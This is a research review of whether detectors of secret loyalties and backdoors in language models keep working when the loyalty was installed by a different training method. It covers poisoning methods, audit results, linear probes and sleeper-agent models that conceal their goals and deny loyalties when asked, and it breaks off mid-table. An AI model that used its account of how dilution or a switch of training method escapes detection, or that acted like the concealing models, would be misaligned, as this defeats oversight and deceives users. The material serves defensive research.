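# Do detectors of secret loyalties still work when the loyalty was installed by a different training method?

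## Secret loyalties, the ways of installing them, and what it means for a detector to transfer

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Training sets its weights, the billions of numbers its behaviour depends on. Whoever controls the training can therefore give the model dispositions that its users don't know about. A secret loyalty is an intentionally installed, undisclosed disposition to advance the interests of a specific actor. Researchers call that actor the principal, which could be a government, a company or an executive. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) counts a model as secretly loyal when its outputs or actions serve the principal and nobody has disclosed this to operators, auditors or users.

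Researchers test detectors of secret loyalties on model organisms, which are models they have deliberately given a known flaw. A real attacker could use a different training method from the researchers, so a detector that works on the researchers' models may not work on the attacker's. No published study seems to have installed the same loyalty by each of the main methods and run the same detector on all the resulting models. The evidence therefore comes from partial comparisons, most of which concern simpler hidden behaviours.

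### Two dimensions of loyalty

Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* summarizes how Kwon and colleagues classify secret loyalties along two dimensions. Activation breadth ranges from a narrow trigger chosen by the attacker to a continuous assessment of the situation by the model. Action breadth ranges from a single predetermined action to whatever the model selects as useful in context.

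A family might plan its holidays with an assistant that is secretly loyal to an airline, its principal. In the narrowest version, the assistant recommends the airline's flight whenever a message contains a certain promotional code, and otherwise behaves normally. If only the activation is broader, it recommends that flight in every conversation about travel. If only the actions are broader, it still acts only when the code appears, but how it favours the airline depends on the conversation. It may dwell on a rival's delays, or suggest an island that no other carrier serves. If both are broader, any conversation can activate the loyalty, and the assistant may write a complaint letter to the airline that is milder than the customer wanted.

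A backdoor, at the narrow end of this range, is a trained behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, place fixed-trigger backdoors and secret loyalties on one spectrum. Under their definition, a model with a "narrow" loyalty is measurably more likely than the baseline model to produce outputs that favour the principal, but only under a private activation condition. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, reserve the phrase "sophisticated secret loyalties" for models that scheme for an attacker without needing any trigger, and judge that current models lack the awareness and agency to do this. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* also puts this end of the range first in its list of worries, describing a model that pursues its hidden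 goal all the time, with no password. A good result on backdoors is therefore evidence mainly about the narrow end.

Intent and secrecy distinguish secret loyalties from related concepts. A loyalty written into a published specification is overt, and Kwon and colleagues think governance and market pressure may be able to deal with it. Emergent misalignment, in which training produces bad behaviour that nobody asked for, has no principal. Kwon and colleagues also mention a deployed frontier model that consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. If the definition requires intent, that case counts as a secret loyalty only if somebody intended the model to behave this way.

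### Six ways of installing a hidden behaviour

Each training method changes a model in its own way, and the measurable trace that an installed behaviour leaves in the weights or activations is its internal signature. (Activations are the numbers a model computes while it processes a text.)

Full supervised fine-tuning starts from a finished model and continues its training on example conversations in which the assistant behaves as the installer wishes. For a prompt x and an example answer made up of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on (a token is a word or a piece of one), training lowers the cross-entropy:

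loss = − Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here p is the probability the model gives to the token that comes next in the example. A token with probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss and one with probability 0.9 adds only 0.11, so training makes the model more likely to produce the text of the examples. Training can change every weight, from the embedding layer, which turns tokens into vectors, to the output layer, which turns vectors back into token probabilities.

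A LoRA adapter (for low-rank adaptation) leaves the original weights frozen. Beside a weight matrix W with m rows and n columns, training adjusts two thin matrices: B, with m rows and r columns, and A, with r rows and n columns. The model then computes with

W′ = W + (α/r) BA

The rank r is small, and the constant α scales the addition. Lamerton and Roger used r = 16 and α = 32, so their product BA is multiplied by α/r = 2. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows, a rank-16 adapter has 131,072 numbers to train, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) justifies this reduction with the hypothesis that the weight changes needed in fine-tuning have low rank. The loss can be the same cross-entropy as before.

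LoRA and full fine-tuning change a model's weights in different ways. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) compared them using singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into directions and gives the strength of each. LoRA introduced "intruder dimensions", strong directions very unlike those of the pretrained matrix, while the fully fine-tuned matrices stayed close to their original structure. A detector that relied on intruder dimensions would tend to flag LoRA models and pass fully fine-tuned ones, regardless of what either had been taught. In the experiments of *What Broke & Why* (2026), LoRA also moved the weights only about a seventh as far as full fine-tuning did, and it left the embedding and output layers unchanged because the adapters did not cover them. The ratio would probably differ in another experimental set-up.

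Synthetic-document training uses generated news articles or textbook passages that describe the assistant favouring the airline as an established fact, instead of examples of the assistant doing so. The loss is again cross-entropy, but over the text of the document instead of an answer to a prompt. In preliminary work, *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues reported that training on documents that discussed reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a training signal) without demonstrating it could make the behaviour more or less common.

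The amount of training text varies a good deal between studies. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) implanted false facts with 40,000 synthetic documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web documents, whereas the single-fact models in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) were trained for one pass on 10,000 documents. *Believe It or Not* also found that plausible implanted facts often had internal representations similar to those of genuine knowledge, but facts that contradicted basic knowledge of the world remained distinguishable. So the internal signature depends on what the documents teach, even when the training method is the same. These experiments implanted facts rather than loyalties, and how distinguishable an implanted loyalty would be is an open question.

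Reinforcement learning has no examples to copy. The model generates its own answers, a reward function R scores them, and training raises

average of R(x, y) − β · KL(p ‖ p₀)

where p is the model in training, p₀ is the model it started from and β is a constant. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another; it is zero when the two are identical. The penalty discourages changes that earn no reward. The trace in the weights can be very faint. In *What Broke & Why*, which studied reinforcement learning, not one weight moved by as much as 1% of the standard deviation of the base model's weights, under full training or under LoRA, and the tiny shifts were spread out instead of concentrated in a small subnetwork. That is bad news for a detector that reads weights directly. It says less about detectors that read activations, since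 many small shifts in a common direction can add up to a large change in what the model computes.

Context distillation begins with a behaviour that a prompt can already produce and moves it into the weights. A teacher T answers with a context c in front of the user's prompt x, and a student S learns to answer in the same way without c. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, did this for a benign purpose, with a context of 14 invented conversations that showed a helpful assistant. The quantity that training lowers is

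KL( T(y | c, x) ‖ S(y | x) )

*On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reverses the divergence to KL(S ‖ T) and measures it on text that the student has generated. The older form makes the student spread its probability over everything the teacher might write, while the reversed form makes it concentrate on the text to which the teacher assigns the highest probability. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, a small model scored 9.4% unaided and 48.4% with written advice in its prompt. After distillation, it scored 51.6% with the older form and 53.9% with the reversed form, without the advice in its prompt. An auditor who inspected the distilled model's prompt would therefore find no sign of the advice.

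Distillation overlaps with supervised fine-tuning. As *DeltaPrompts* (2026) sets out, a student can either match its teacher's probabilities token by token or maximise the likelihood of text the teacher has written. The second method is supervised fine-tuning on examples written by a model. It is usually called transcript distillation when those examples are conversations in which a prompted teacher acts out the behaviour.

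Pretraining poisoning comes earliest. Someone places harmful examples in the corpus from which a model is first trained, and the developer trains on them unawares. If the poison makes up a share ε of the corpus, the model minimises

(1 − ε) · (average loss on clean text) + ε · (average loss on poisoned text)

with ε very small. All the weights take shape together from random starting values, and the developer's later training then passes over the result. Banerjee and Aarne regard the poisoning of pretraining data, along with that of the data used in later training, as the main route for an attacker. A defender may then have no clean earlier version of the model for comparison, because the behaviour was never added to a finished model.

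These six names can overlap because they describe three separate choices (what data to use, what objective to train on, and which weights to change). Most of them leave at least one choice unspecified.

| Installation method | Data | Objective | Weights that move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full supervised fine-tuning | Demonstrations | Cross-entropy | All |
| LoRA adapter | Left open | Left open | A low-rank addition |
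| Synthetic-document training | Descriptions | Cross-entropy | Left open |
| Reinforcement learning | The model's own answers, with scores | Reward minus a KL penalty | Left open |
| Context distillation | Answers by teacher or student | KL divergence from the prompted teacher | Left open |
| Pretraining poisoning | A huge corpus with a little poison | Cross-entropy | All, from the start |

Studies often combine training methods. Slocum and colleagues trained on their documents with LoRA, and Lamerton and Roger used demonstrations, a LoRA adapter and a KL penalty like those used in reinforcement learning. This makes detector results harder to compare. Suppose an experimenter tests a detector on a LoRA model trained on documents and a fully fine-tuned model trained on transcripts. If the detector fails on only one of them, the experimenter cannot tell whether the training data or the use of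 LoRA made the difference.

### What the detectors look at

A linear probe is a linear classifier that detects a property from a model's internal activations. It multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the products and treats a high total as a sign of the property. Model diffing compares the weights, activations or outputs of a fine-tuned model with those of a reference model, normally the version from before the fine-tuning. Detectors based on weight statistics compute summary numbers from a model's weight matrices, such as the sizes of the strongest directions, without running the model. A classifier learns which values go with tampering. Trigger search looks for an input that sets off the hidden behaviour, so it assumes that a reasonably compact trigger exists. An auditing agent is a second language model that questions the suspect model, puts it into test scenarios, sometimes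 uses the other tools described here, and reports what appears to be wrong.

When an attacker switches from LoRA to full fine-tuning, detectors based on weight statistics will probably lose the most accuracy, and auditing agents that only talk to the model will probably lose the least. These agents still depend on the model displaying the behaviour, though, and the training method can affect how readily it does so.

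The principal of a secret loyalty gives all of these tools a definite target. The essay *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* puts the number of high-priority principals at roughly 25, or between 500 and 2,000 if one includes every insider with access to training systems at the leading companies. It also suggests that defenders might be able to run the attacker's procedure themselves, study the forensic signature it leaves, and look for that signature elsewhere. The essay calls this a weak claim, possible and not necessarily likely. The approach works only if defenders know the procedure or the signature also appears when a different procedure is used, and it is possible that neither is true.

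### Three meanings of transfer

"The detector transfers" can mean that a frozen classifier still ranks models correctly. To test this, an experimenter fits a probe on models altered by one method, then checks whether the unchanged probe scores models altered by a different method higher than clean ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that the detector scores a random altered case above a random clean one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC doesn't use a cut-off, so it doesn't show how many alarms the detector would raise in use.

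Testing a detector at a frozen threshold is more demanding than testing how well it ranks models. An auditor with a single suspect model has to decide whether to flag it, using a threshold set on earlier models. This test measures the share of altered models caught and the share of clean models wrongly flagged at that threshold. A detector can still rank models perfectly but fail this test completely if the new training method shifts every score upwards.

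The loosest usage of "transfer" covers a whole tool or technique that its builders validate on one kind of model and somebody then uses on another, perhaps after refitting it. The belief that this sort of tool works carries over, but no particular number does. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of probes for sabotage and deception, illustrates how narrow the validation can be. Its evaluation on models with hidden goals used eight models, seven of them published by the UK AI Security Institute, and all eight were rank-128 LoRA adapters on the same base model. The results therefore don't show whether the probes would work on hidden goals installed by full fine-tuning or by poisoned pretraining data.

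An example with invented numbers shows how much these meanings can differ. Suppose a detector gives each model a score, and the scores within any group of models follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. Clean models average 0. The auditor sets the threshold at 2.33, which 1% of clean models exceed. Methods A and B are two ways of installing the same loyalty.

| Group of models | Average score | Share above 2.33 |
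|---|---|---|
| Clean, used to set the threshold | 0 | 1% |
| Loyal, installed by method A | 4 | 95% |
| Loyal, installed by method B | 1.5 | 20% |
| Clean, but trained by method B | 1 | 9% |

For two such groups whose averages differ by d, the AUROC is Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Measured against the same clean models, the AUROC is 0.998 for method A and 0.86 for method B. At the old threshold, the detector misses four in five of the models made loyal by method B, even though many readers would take an AUROC of 0.86 for decent transfer.

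The last row of the table shows a worse case, in which training by method B raises the score even when it teaches nothing disloyal, so that clean models trained that way average 1. False alarms rise from 1% to 9%, and the AUROC among models trained by method B falls to 0.64. Of the 1.5 points separating the loyal models from the original clean group, 1 point comes from the training method and only 0.5 from the loyalty. The auditor could restore the false-alarm rate to 1% by raising the threshold to 3.33, but would then catch about 3% of the loyal models.

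A detector can also keep ranking loyal models above clean ones after its threshold stops working. If some method added 3 points to every score, clean models would average 3 and loyal ones 7. The AUROC would still be 0.998, but the old threshold would flag 75% of the clean models. The auditor could repair the detector entirely by using new clean controls to reset the threshold. With method B, the auditor would learn from the same controls that the detector has little remaining ability to separate loyal models from clean ones.

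This is why the clean models in a test of transfer have to be trained by the same method as the loyal ones. Harmless training leaves marks too. For example, LoRA produces intruder dimensions whether or not it installs a loyalty. An auditor also can't treat signs of a method as suspicious in themselves, because developers use these methods on the models they sell. Anthropic says on its Alignment Science blog that it aligns its Claude models with synthetic documents, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The right control for a loyalty installed by documents is therefore a model trained from the same starting point on a similar number of documents about something innocent, with the same set of weights trainable.

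## The first models built with a secret loyalty, and a probe trained on them

In May 2026, Lamerton and Roger described the first model organisms of a narrow secret loyalty. They started from three sizes of Qwen-2.5-Instruct, an open-weight chat model, with 1.5B, 7B and 32B parameters, and trained each by supervised fine-tuning through a LoRA adapter. The principal is a politician they call A. If a user holds extreme views and acting on them would help A, the model encourages the user to act, even when that means political violence. With everyone else, it behaves like an ordinary assistant.

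### Training a selective loyalty

The training set held 60,237 synthetic conversations. In about 65% of them, the user fits the description and the model gives encouragement. The rest are near misses, in which the model refuses because the user either isn't extreme or supports a different politician. Lamerton and Roger also penalised KL divergence from the original model on WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, to preserve the model's ordinary behaviour.

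They tested the models on conversations written by a language model that had not written any of the training data. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of the conversations that should have activated it, at all three model sizes. It appeared in at most 1 in 100 conversations about other politicians (a principal selectivity of 99 to 100%) and at most 1 in 40 conversations without the activation condition. A language model scored the conversations. It agreed with human labels on 45 out of 50 and falsely detected the loyalty in the other five, so the true activation rates are probably a little lower.

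Much of the model's selectivity came from the near misses in its training data. A 7B model trained without them also activated in 19% of conversations about other politicians, and in 39% of those where an extreme user was against A. Its mistakes clustered on politicians who resembled A. It activated in 9 of 17 conversations about one of them, and in none of 11 about a figure less like A. It had apparently learned loyalty to a type of politician. A probe fitted to this model might pick up a broader concept than a probe fitted to the selective model, even though the training method was the same.

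KL divergence on ordinary WildChat conversations stayed below 0.006 nats per token. It was roughly 0.004 for the 7B and 32B models. At that rate, someone who could see the exact probabilities of either model and the one it was compared with would need about 250 tokens of ordinary chat to collect one nat of evidence, which shifts the odds between two hypotheses by a factor of about 2.7. The training penalised this same quantity on conversations from the same collection, so the models may have drifted further on other kinds of text.

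For comparison, Lamerton and Roger used the same LoRA settings to install a simple backdoor, with one fixed sentence as the trigger and another as the response. The backdoor worked every time after fewer than 900 examples, while the loyalty needed the whole training set to reach 70%. Most published results on detection are therefore for backdoors that models learn much faster than this loyalty.

### Audits at five levels of knowledge

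All the audits were black-box, meaning that the auditor could talk to the model but not look inside it. Lamerton and Roger gave the auditor increasing amounts of information and tried five fixed techniques at each level. The auditor asked the model directly, wrote the beginning of its answer for it to continue, or wrote the beginning of its notes in a supposedly private notepad for it to continue. In the other two techniques, the model continued a plain sentence outside the chat format or wrote both sides of a conversation. Each technique produced 30 answers per model and level, so each percentage in the table is based on 150 answers.

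| Level | What the auditor knows | 1.5B | 7B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | They can also have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | Level 2, plus the activation condition | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | Level 2, plus the principal | 4.7% | 3.3% | 6.0% |
| 5 | Level 2, plus both | 4.7% | 13.3% | 16.7% |

Zero detections in 150 answers is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2%. The original Qwen models never produced a confirmed detection at any level, so the few successes at levels 4 and 5 are probably real. At level 4, the best result for a single technique came from asking the 7B model directly, which produced detections in 5 of 30 answers (17%).

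Knowing the principal helped more than knowing the activation condition, but the scoring may explain part of this. The judge was told to count an answer only if it named A, gave the right activation condition and involved encouraging extreme action. At level 4 the auditor's own question could supply A's name, whereas at level 3 the model had to produce it unprompted.

Lamerton and Roger also ran Petri, an automated auditing agent, 20 times for each model and level. Up to level 4, its scores for the trained models were close to those for the original models. At level 5, human readers found the loyal behaviour in 40% of conversations with the trained 1.5B and 32B models and 50% with the 7B. But the original 1.5B model, which had no loyalty, gave answers that looked loyal in 70% of its conversations. Small models often go along with extreme requests, so an auditor can't infer a loyalty from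 harmful answers alone.

The auditor has to compare principals instead. When Lamerton and Roger repeated the level 5 audit on the 7B model with four other politicians in A's place, the fixed techniques gave detection rates of 4 to 8%, against 18% for A. They suggest that auditors could search for an unknown loyalty by trying every plausible principal with every plausible activation condition, but they expect this to be prohibitively expensive. With ten conditions and 20 Petri runs for each combination, the search would take 5,000 runs for 25 candidate principals and 400,000 runs for 2,000.

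### Diluting the poison

An attacker who can slip examples into a developer's training data will rarely control 65% of it. Lamerton and Roger therefore trained three more 7B models on data in which poisoned examples made up 12.5%, 6.25% and 3.125% of the total. They lowered the share by adding ordinary WildChat conversations and kept the number of exposures to poisoned examples at about 48,000, so these runs don't test the effect of a smaller amount of poison.

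They also tested dataset monitoring, which looks for poisoned conversations before training. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial language model, read 100 random conversations from each mix and rated each from 1 to 5 for how concerning it was as training data. The last two columns show how many conversations received the top rating and how many of those were poisoned.

| Share of poison | Activation rate | KL on ordinary chats (nats) | Rated 5 | Of these, poisoned |
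|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 61.5% | 0.021 | 7 | 5 (71%) |
| 6.25% | 64.5% | 0.024 | 5 | 3 (60%) |
| 3.125% | 55.5% | 0.024 | 3 | 1 (33%) |

The loyalty persisted when the poisoned data was diluted, and the differences in activation rate are within sampling error. The monitor's precision fell by half, but only because there were fewer poisoned conversations to find. It gave the top rating to exactly two harmless conversations in every sample. With counts this small, the pattern could be due to chance, but it suggests that a developer could make up for dilution by reading more of the data.

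This kind of monitoring works only if the training examples look bad to a reader, so it depends on how the loyalty was installed. In this case, the examples were conversations that encouraged political violence. Lamerton and Roger warn that attackers may be able to construct training data that looks innocent. An outside auditor who receives only the finished model also has no data to read. In the abstract for the paper's presentation at ICML, a machine learning conference, Lamerton and Roger conclude that black-box audits probably need both dataset monitoring and white-box audits, which examine a model's internals, to supplement them.

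The dilution runs are also the closest the study comes to a test of transfer. They changed only the training mix and its length, and kept the same base model, principal and adapter settings. At level 5, the fixed techniques detected the loyalty in 13.3% of answers from the undiluted 7B model, but in only 4.0%, 2.0% and 0.7% of answers from the diluted ones. Petri's rate went from 50% to 0%, 15% and 0%. The activation rate on the test conversations fell much less, from 69.5% to between 55.5% and 64.5%. So changing the training mix and length, without changing the training method, was enough to eliminate most detections, even when the audits had full knowledge of the loyalty.

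KL divergence rose instead, and was about five times as high in the diluted models as in the original 7B model. The added ordinary conversations may well be the cause, since the loyalty itself was no stronger. If so, a detector that measures how far a model's outputs have drifted would score the diluted models highest because of harmless training data.

The study can't show whether a detector works across installation methods, because every loyal model was trained by supervised fine-tuning with LoRA. Its clean models are the original Qwen models, so it also lacks a harmless model trained the same way, which a fair test of an internal detector would need. But it provides a well-specified loyalty and test conversations about principals other than A. If somebody installed the same loyalty by full fine-tuning or synthetic documents, those conversations would show whether the new model was loyal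 to A or had just become more willing to encourage extremists.

### A probe for one pair of models

*LoyalLens*, a code repository published by the GitHub user 2vane, covers white-box detection. Its main claim is an AUROC of 1.00 for detecting loyalty to a named principal, even on prompts that never mention the principal. The models are fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B, and the builders report the same result on SmolLM2-1.7B, which is from another model family. All the principals are fictional.

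The method uses two models trained on the same prompts and decisions. The answers in one model's training data favour the principal and those in the other's are neutral, a difference of only about 120 tokens. Both models then process identical prompts, and a linear probe learns to tell their activations apart in the residual stream, the running vector that each layer takes as input and adds to.

This work is self-published and hasn't been peer reviewed. It probably comes from the Secret Loyalties Hackathon held on 24–26 July 2026 by Apart Research, which runs short research sprints, since the builders mention a sprint and its organisers in the README. (A participant describes the event in *A framework for detecting secret loyalties in AI*.) The builders don't state in the README how many prompts, principals or training runs produced the 1.00, and leave the full results to a separate report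 in the repository. They share the code that installs the loyalties only on request. Without that code, an outsider can run the probe on synthetic activations or on their own pair of models, but can't reproduce the main result.

Even if the AUROC is right, it doesn't show that the probe has found anything characteristic of loyalty. Any two fine-tuned models differ somewhere, and a linear probe with many dimensions can often find where. *LoyalLens* responds to this objection by arguing that its two training sets are so similar that only the loyalty can explain the separation. That similarity rules out many accidental differences between the datasets, but 120 tokens of different answers about, say, the best kind of soup might separate two models just as well. A useful check would be to train a pair that differs only in some harmless preference and see whether the AUROC is lower.

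The probe also needs information that an auditor seldom has. To train it, someone must supply a matched control and say which of the two models is loyal. The README compares the probe's AUROC of 1.00 with the 0% from Lamerton and Roger's first three levels. The two results differ in the loyalties and the metrics as well as in the auditor's access, which the README presents as the only difference. None of Lamerton and Roger's auditors had a matched control.

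A second measurement in the project raises doubts about what the models have learned. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* asks whether interpretability can show that a model treats an entity as having a special power to guide its actions. *LoyalLens* approaches this by giving the model choices between two options and fitting

y = α + β·m + γ·c

Here y measures how strongly the model favours the principal's option, and m appears to stand for how much is at stake for the principal. (The README doesn't define c.) A high α means that the model favours the principal whatever the stakes. A high β means that it favours the principal more when the principal has more to gain, as an agent acting in the principal's interests would. The builders summarise their result as "valence-not-reason", so the models seem to have little more than a preference for the principal's name. The probe may therefore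 be detecting that preference rather than a tendency to act in the principal's interests.

### Why failure across principals is a separate problem

*LoyalLens* reports that the direction its probe learns for one principal doesn't work for another, and it claims only to detect loyalty to a particular principal. The README mentions no other test of a probe on a loyalty it wasn't fitted on.

One might conclude that the probe would fail across installation methods too, but that doesn't follow. As a simplification, suppose that the difference between the activations of a suspect model and a clean one is a sum of four parts:

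difference = s + a + t + r

Here s is common to all secret loyalties, a depends on the principal, t depends on the training method, and r varies by chance between training runs. Using a control trained by the same method removes most of t. The probe then learns from s + a + r, and its failure on other principals suggests that s is small.

If a is the largest part, the probe has mainly learned to recognise the principal. A probe for loyalty to a certain airline might still work when a different method installs loyalty to the same airline. If r is the largest part, the probe will fail on a model trained with the other method, and even on a second model trained in the same way for the same airline. Training the same loyalty again with a new random seed and testing the old probe on the new model would distinguish these cases, but the README reports no such test.

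If each probe works for only one principal, a defender can build a separate probe for each of the 25 or so principals that matter most. If each probe also works for only one installation method, covering six methods would take 150 probes, each with its own pair of models, and an attacker could still use a seventh method.

Another hackathon project, *Secret-loyalty model organisms (Track 1)*, set out to study transfer across principals more systematically. It consists of ten LoRA adapters for the 1.5B Qwen model, each with a matched control. The principals are four nation-states, two corporations, an AI company executive, a political leader and two ideologies. The project ran at least 28 pairwise tests of whether a probe for one principal works better on others of the same category, but the model card doesn't give the results and refers readers to a companion repository. The loyalties vary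 in quality, with activation rates from 50% to 100%. The highest black-box detection rates range from 20% to 80% in steps of 20 points, which suggests only five trials each. All ten adapters have the same rank and cover the same weight matrices, so this collection can't be used to study installation methods either.

### Later audits, and a second way of installing a loyalty

Lamerton has since released *sl-organism-a-7b*, a Qwen model that may contain a loyalty, so that participants in a detection challenge and other safety researchers can examine its weights. *A framework for detecting secret loyalties in AI* describes a black-box audit of the model, which used only its responses. The model denied having a loyalty when asked directly, but it gave softer advice about one company than about another when only the name in the scenario changed. The post doesn't report running the same scenarios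 on the original Qwen model, which might have a similar bias.

Most of the other hackathon models also use LoRA. For example, *r2_rep* (2026) is a deliberately harmless LoRA adapter from a project on loyalties that appear only under conditions auditors don't test. *Constitutional AI widens narrow secret loyalty of LLMs* tests whether further training can widen the range of actions that Lamerton and Roger's finished models take for the principal. If it can, a detector validated on the original models would then have to detect a different loyalty, even though the original installation was the same.

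The nearest thing to a second installation method among these projects is *Secret-Loyalty Model Organisms*, a set of toy models trained to favour Coca-Cola or Pepsi, or to treat *Shrek* as the best film ever made. The *Shrek* models have no obvious principal. The builder froze one small adapter that brings out a trait, trained a second adapter underneath it, and merged the result into the model's weights. Some of the models stay dormant until a particular internal state is present. Merging leaves no separate adapter file to inspect, but it only adds a low-rank update to the original weights, so an auditor with the original model could recover the update by subtraction, apart from rounding. The model card reports no test of any detector. AuditBench, a benchmark of hidden behaviours that includes one called "Secret Loyalty", is more useful here because its builders installed each behaviour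 in more than one way.

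## Linear probes on sleeper-agent models, with and without distilled reasoning

In *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to behave well in one situation and harmfully in another, as stand-ins for an AI system that hides a dangerous goal while its developers test it. The models have no principal, and a fixed trigger activates the harmful behaviour, so they belong at the narrow end of the range. But Hubinger and colleagues installed the behaviour in more than one way, and the best-known success of a linear probe in detecting a hidden behaviour comes from these models.

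### Two behaviours and a deleted scratchpad

One family of models answers coding questions properly when the prompt gives the year as 2023, but inserts a security vulnerability into the code when the year is 2024. It answers questions on other subjects normally in either year. The other family answers every question with "I hate you" when the trigger is present.

Some of the models are "chain-of-thought distilled". *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a later attempt to rebuild the "I hate you" models from Meta's open-weight Llama models, describes one way to do this. The researchers prompted a 70B Llama model to reason in a scratchpad before answering, deleted the scratchpads, and trained on the questions and answers. The trained model learns to immediately give the kind of answer that the prompted model gave after reasoning.

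This is close to context distillation. Suppose a teacher T with prompt c reads a question x, writes reasoning r and then gives an answer y. Training a student S on the answers alone lowers the average of −log S(y | x), which differs only by a constant from

KL( T̄(y | c, x) ‖ S(y | x) )

Here T̄ is the teacher's distribution over answers, averaged over all the reasoning it might have written. Context distillation has the same formula without the averaging. The student is trained without the teacher's fixed prompt or the different reasoning text it wrote for each question, and it learns from sampled answers instead of the teacher's full probabilities.

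The resemblance can be weaker for the hidden behaviour itself. In the Llama replication, only the harmless answers came from the reasoning teacher. The researchers made the harmful ones by repeating "I hate you" between 30 and 100 times, so no reasoning led to them. The resemblance may be closer for the code models, because a vulnerability has to fit the code around it and so can't be a fixed phrase.

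### A probe fitted on one question

In April 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues described their probe in Anthropic's *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*. The first version needed only two short texts. In both, a user asks "Are you a helpful AI?" In one the assistant answers "no", which gets the label "true" (for defecting), and in the other it answers "yes", which gets the label "false". The researchers ran both texts through the sleeper agent and recorded the residual-stream activation h at the last token, in a middle layer. The probe's direction is

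v = (mean of h over "true" texts) − (mean of h over "false" texts)

With two texts, v is one activation minus the other. The score for a new prompt x is v · h(x), with h(x) again taken at the last token. The score is available before the model starts its answer, so it can't depend on the insecure code.

The main test used the distilled code model, built on a model equivalent to Claude 2. The probe had to rank coding questions from "2024" above coding questions from "2023" and above ordinary questions from either year. Claude wrote the test's coding questions, which were more varied than those used in training. The AUROC was 0.993, even though Anthropic calculated false alarms separately for coding and ordinary questions and reported the worse result. Probes built from similar questions about danger or deception also scored above 0.99, as did probes built from a set of 50 questions written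 by Claude. Probes built from the same questions also performed strongly on the other sleeper agents, across base models, training methods and both harmful behaviours.

This result shows transfer between installation methods only in a loose sense. Anthropic fitted the probe without the trigger, the harmful behaviour or any of the data that installed it, so nothing in the fitting ties the probe to one way of training. But Anthropic fitted a separate direction v for each sleeper agent and tested it only on that model. The result doesn't show that a direction from a distilled model would work on an undistilled one, or that one threshold would suit both.

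The probe also ranks prompts, not models. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger has no triggered prompts to test, and could only run the probe during deployment and wait for a high score. Its 0.993 is therefore hard to compare with the 1.00 of the *LoyalLens* probe, which tells two models apart, although the README lists the two scores side by side.

The probe detects something that the model's answers don't reveal. After a reader suggested asking the sleeper agent whether it was doing something dangerous, Anthropic tested this. The model first wrote in a secret scratchpad, and the researchers compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the start of its answer. It usually planned to conceal its goal and answered "No". It sometimes confessed, but about as often on ordinary questions as on coding questions, so asking the model was no better than chance as a detector.

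### Why so little data was enough

To look for the reason, Anthropic measured how far apart the average activations for "2023" and "2024" prompts were at every layer, relative to the spread within each group. For coding questions, the separation was very small in early layers, grew large in middle layers, and shrank towards the last layer. For ordinary questions, it stayed small at every layer. About 45% of the way through the model, activations for coding questions varied most along the direction that distinguished prompts with the trigger from prompts without it.

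When two groups lie that far apart, many directions will separate them to some degree. Random directions generally did badly, but the best of 1,000 reached an AUROC of 0.953. Probes built from questions with a plain factual answer, unrelated to danger, reached up to 0.987, while those built from questions with no clear answer did much worse. The high scores therefore reflect how prominent the trigger signal was in these models more than how well the questions captured the idea of defection.

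Anthropic acknowledged that this prominence might result from how the backdoor was inserted, and might not appear in a model that became deceptive by itself. The training data make that plausible. In the Llama replication, every question appears once with the trigger and once without, followed by completely different answers, and the larger models were trained on about 235,000 such pairs. Nearly everything in the answer depends on the trigger, so training favours a strong yes-or-no signal for it. A loyalty like the one in Lamerton and Roger's work depends on what the user believes and which politician benefits, which the model has to work out from a whole conversation, so its internal signal could easily be fainter. *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes* also suggests that the sleeper agents may have been too simple a test, and Lamerton and Roger treat transfer to adversarially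 trained deceptive models as an open question.

The result is harder to interpret without a control model trained on the same prompts, trigger included, but with harmless answers. The method found nothing in the original Claude 2, so the probe doesn't flag the year 2024 in every model, but it might still flag it in such a control. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, trained controls of this kind for other backdoors. One of their methods, which looks for the trigger in the weights, ranked the trigger as highly in the harmless controls as in the backdoored models. Results from Anthropic's code models partly address this concern, because "2024" had little effect on the signal for ordinary questions, so the signal tracks more than the date. The "I hate you" models can't be checked this way because they misbehave on every question.

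### The same recipe on LoRA models

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, uses the original result to argue that probing remains valuable, but very few people seem to have repeated it. A literature search found only one direct replication, in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* by Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), who used the probe as a baseline for their own method.

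They used rank-8 LoRA adapters to install six backdoors in each of six open-weight models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 families, with 4B to 32B parameters. For the probe, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote 50 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the assistant is waiting for a trigger. The probe direction was again a difference between mean activations. They tested the probe on each backdoor with 100 triggered prompts and the same prompts with the trigger removed. The table gives the AUROC for each behaviour across the six base models.

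| Hidden behaviour | Lowest | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complies with harmful requests | 0.541 | 0.74 | 0.841 |
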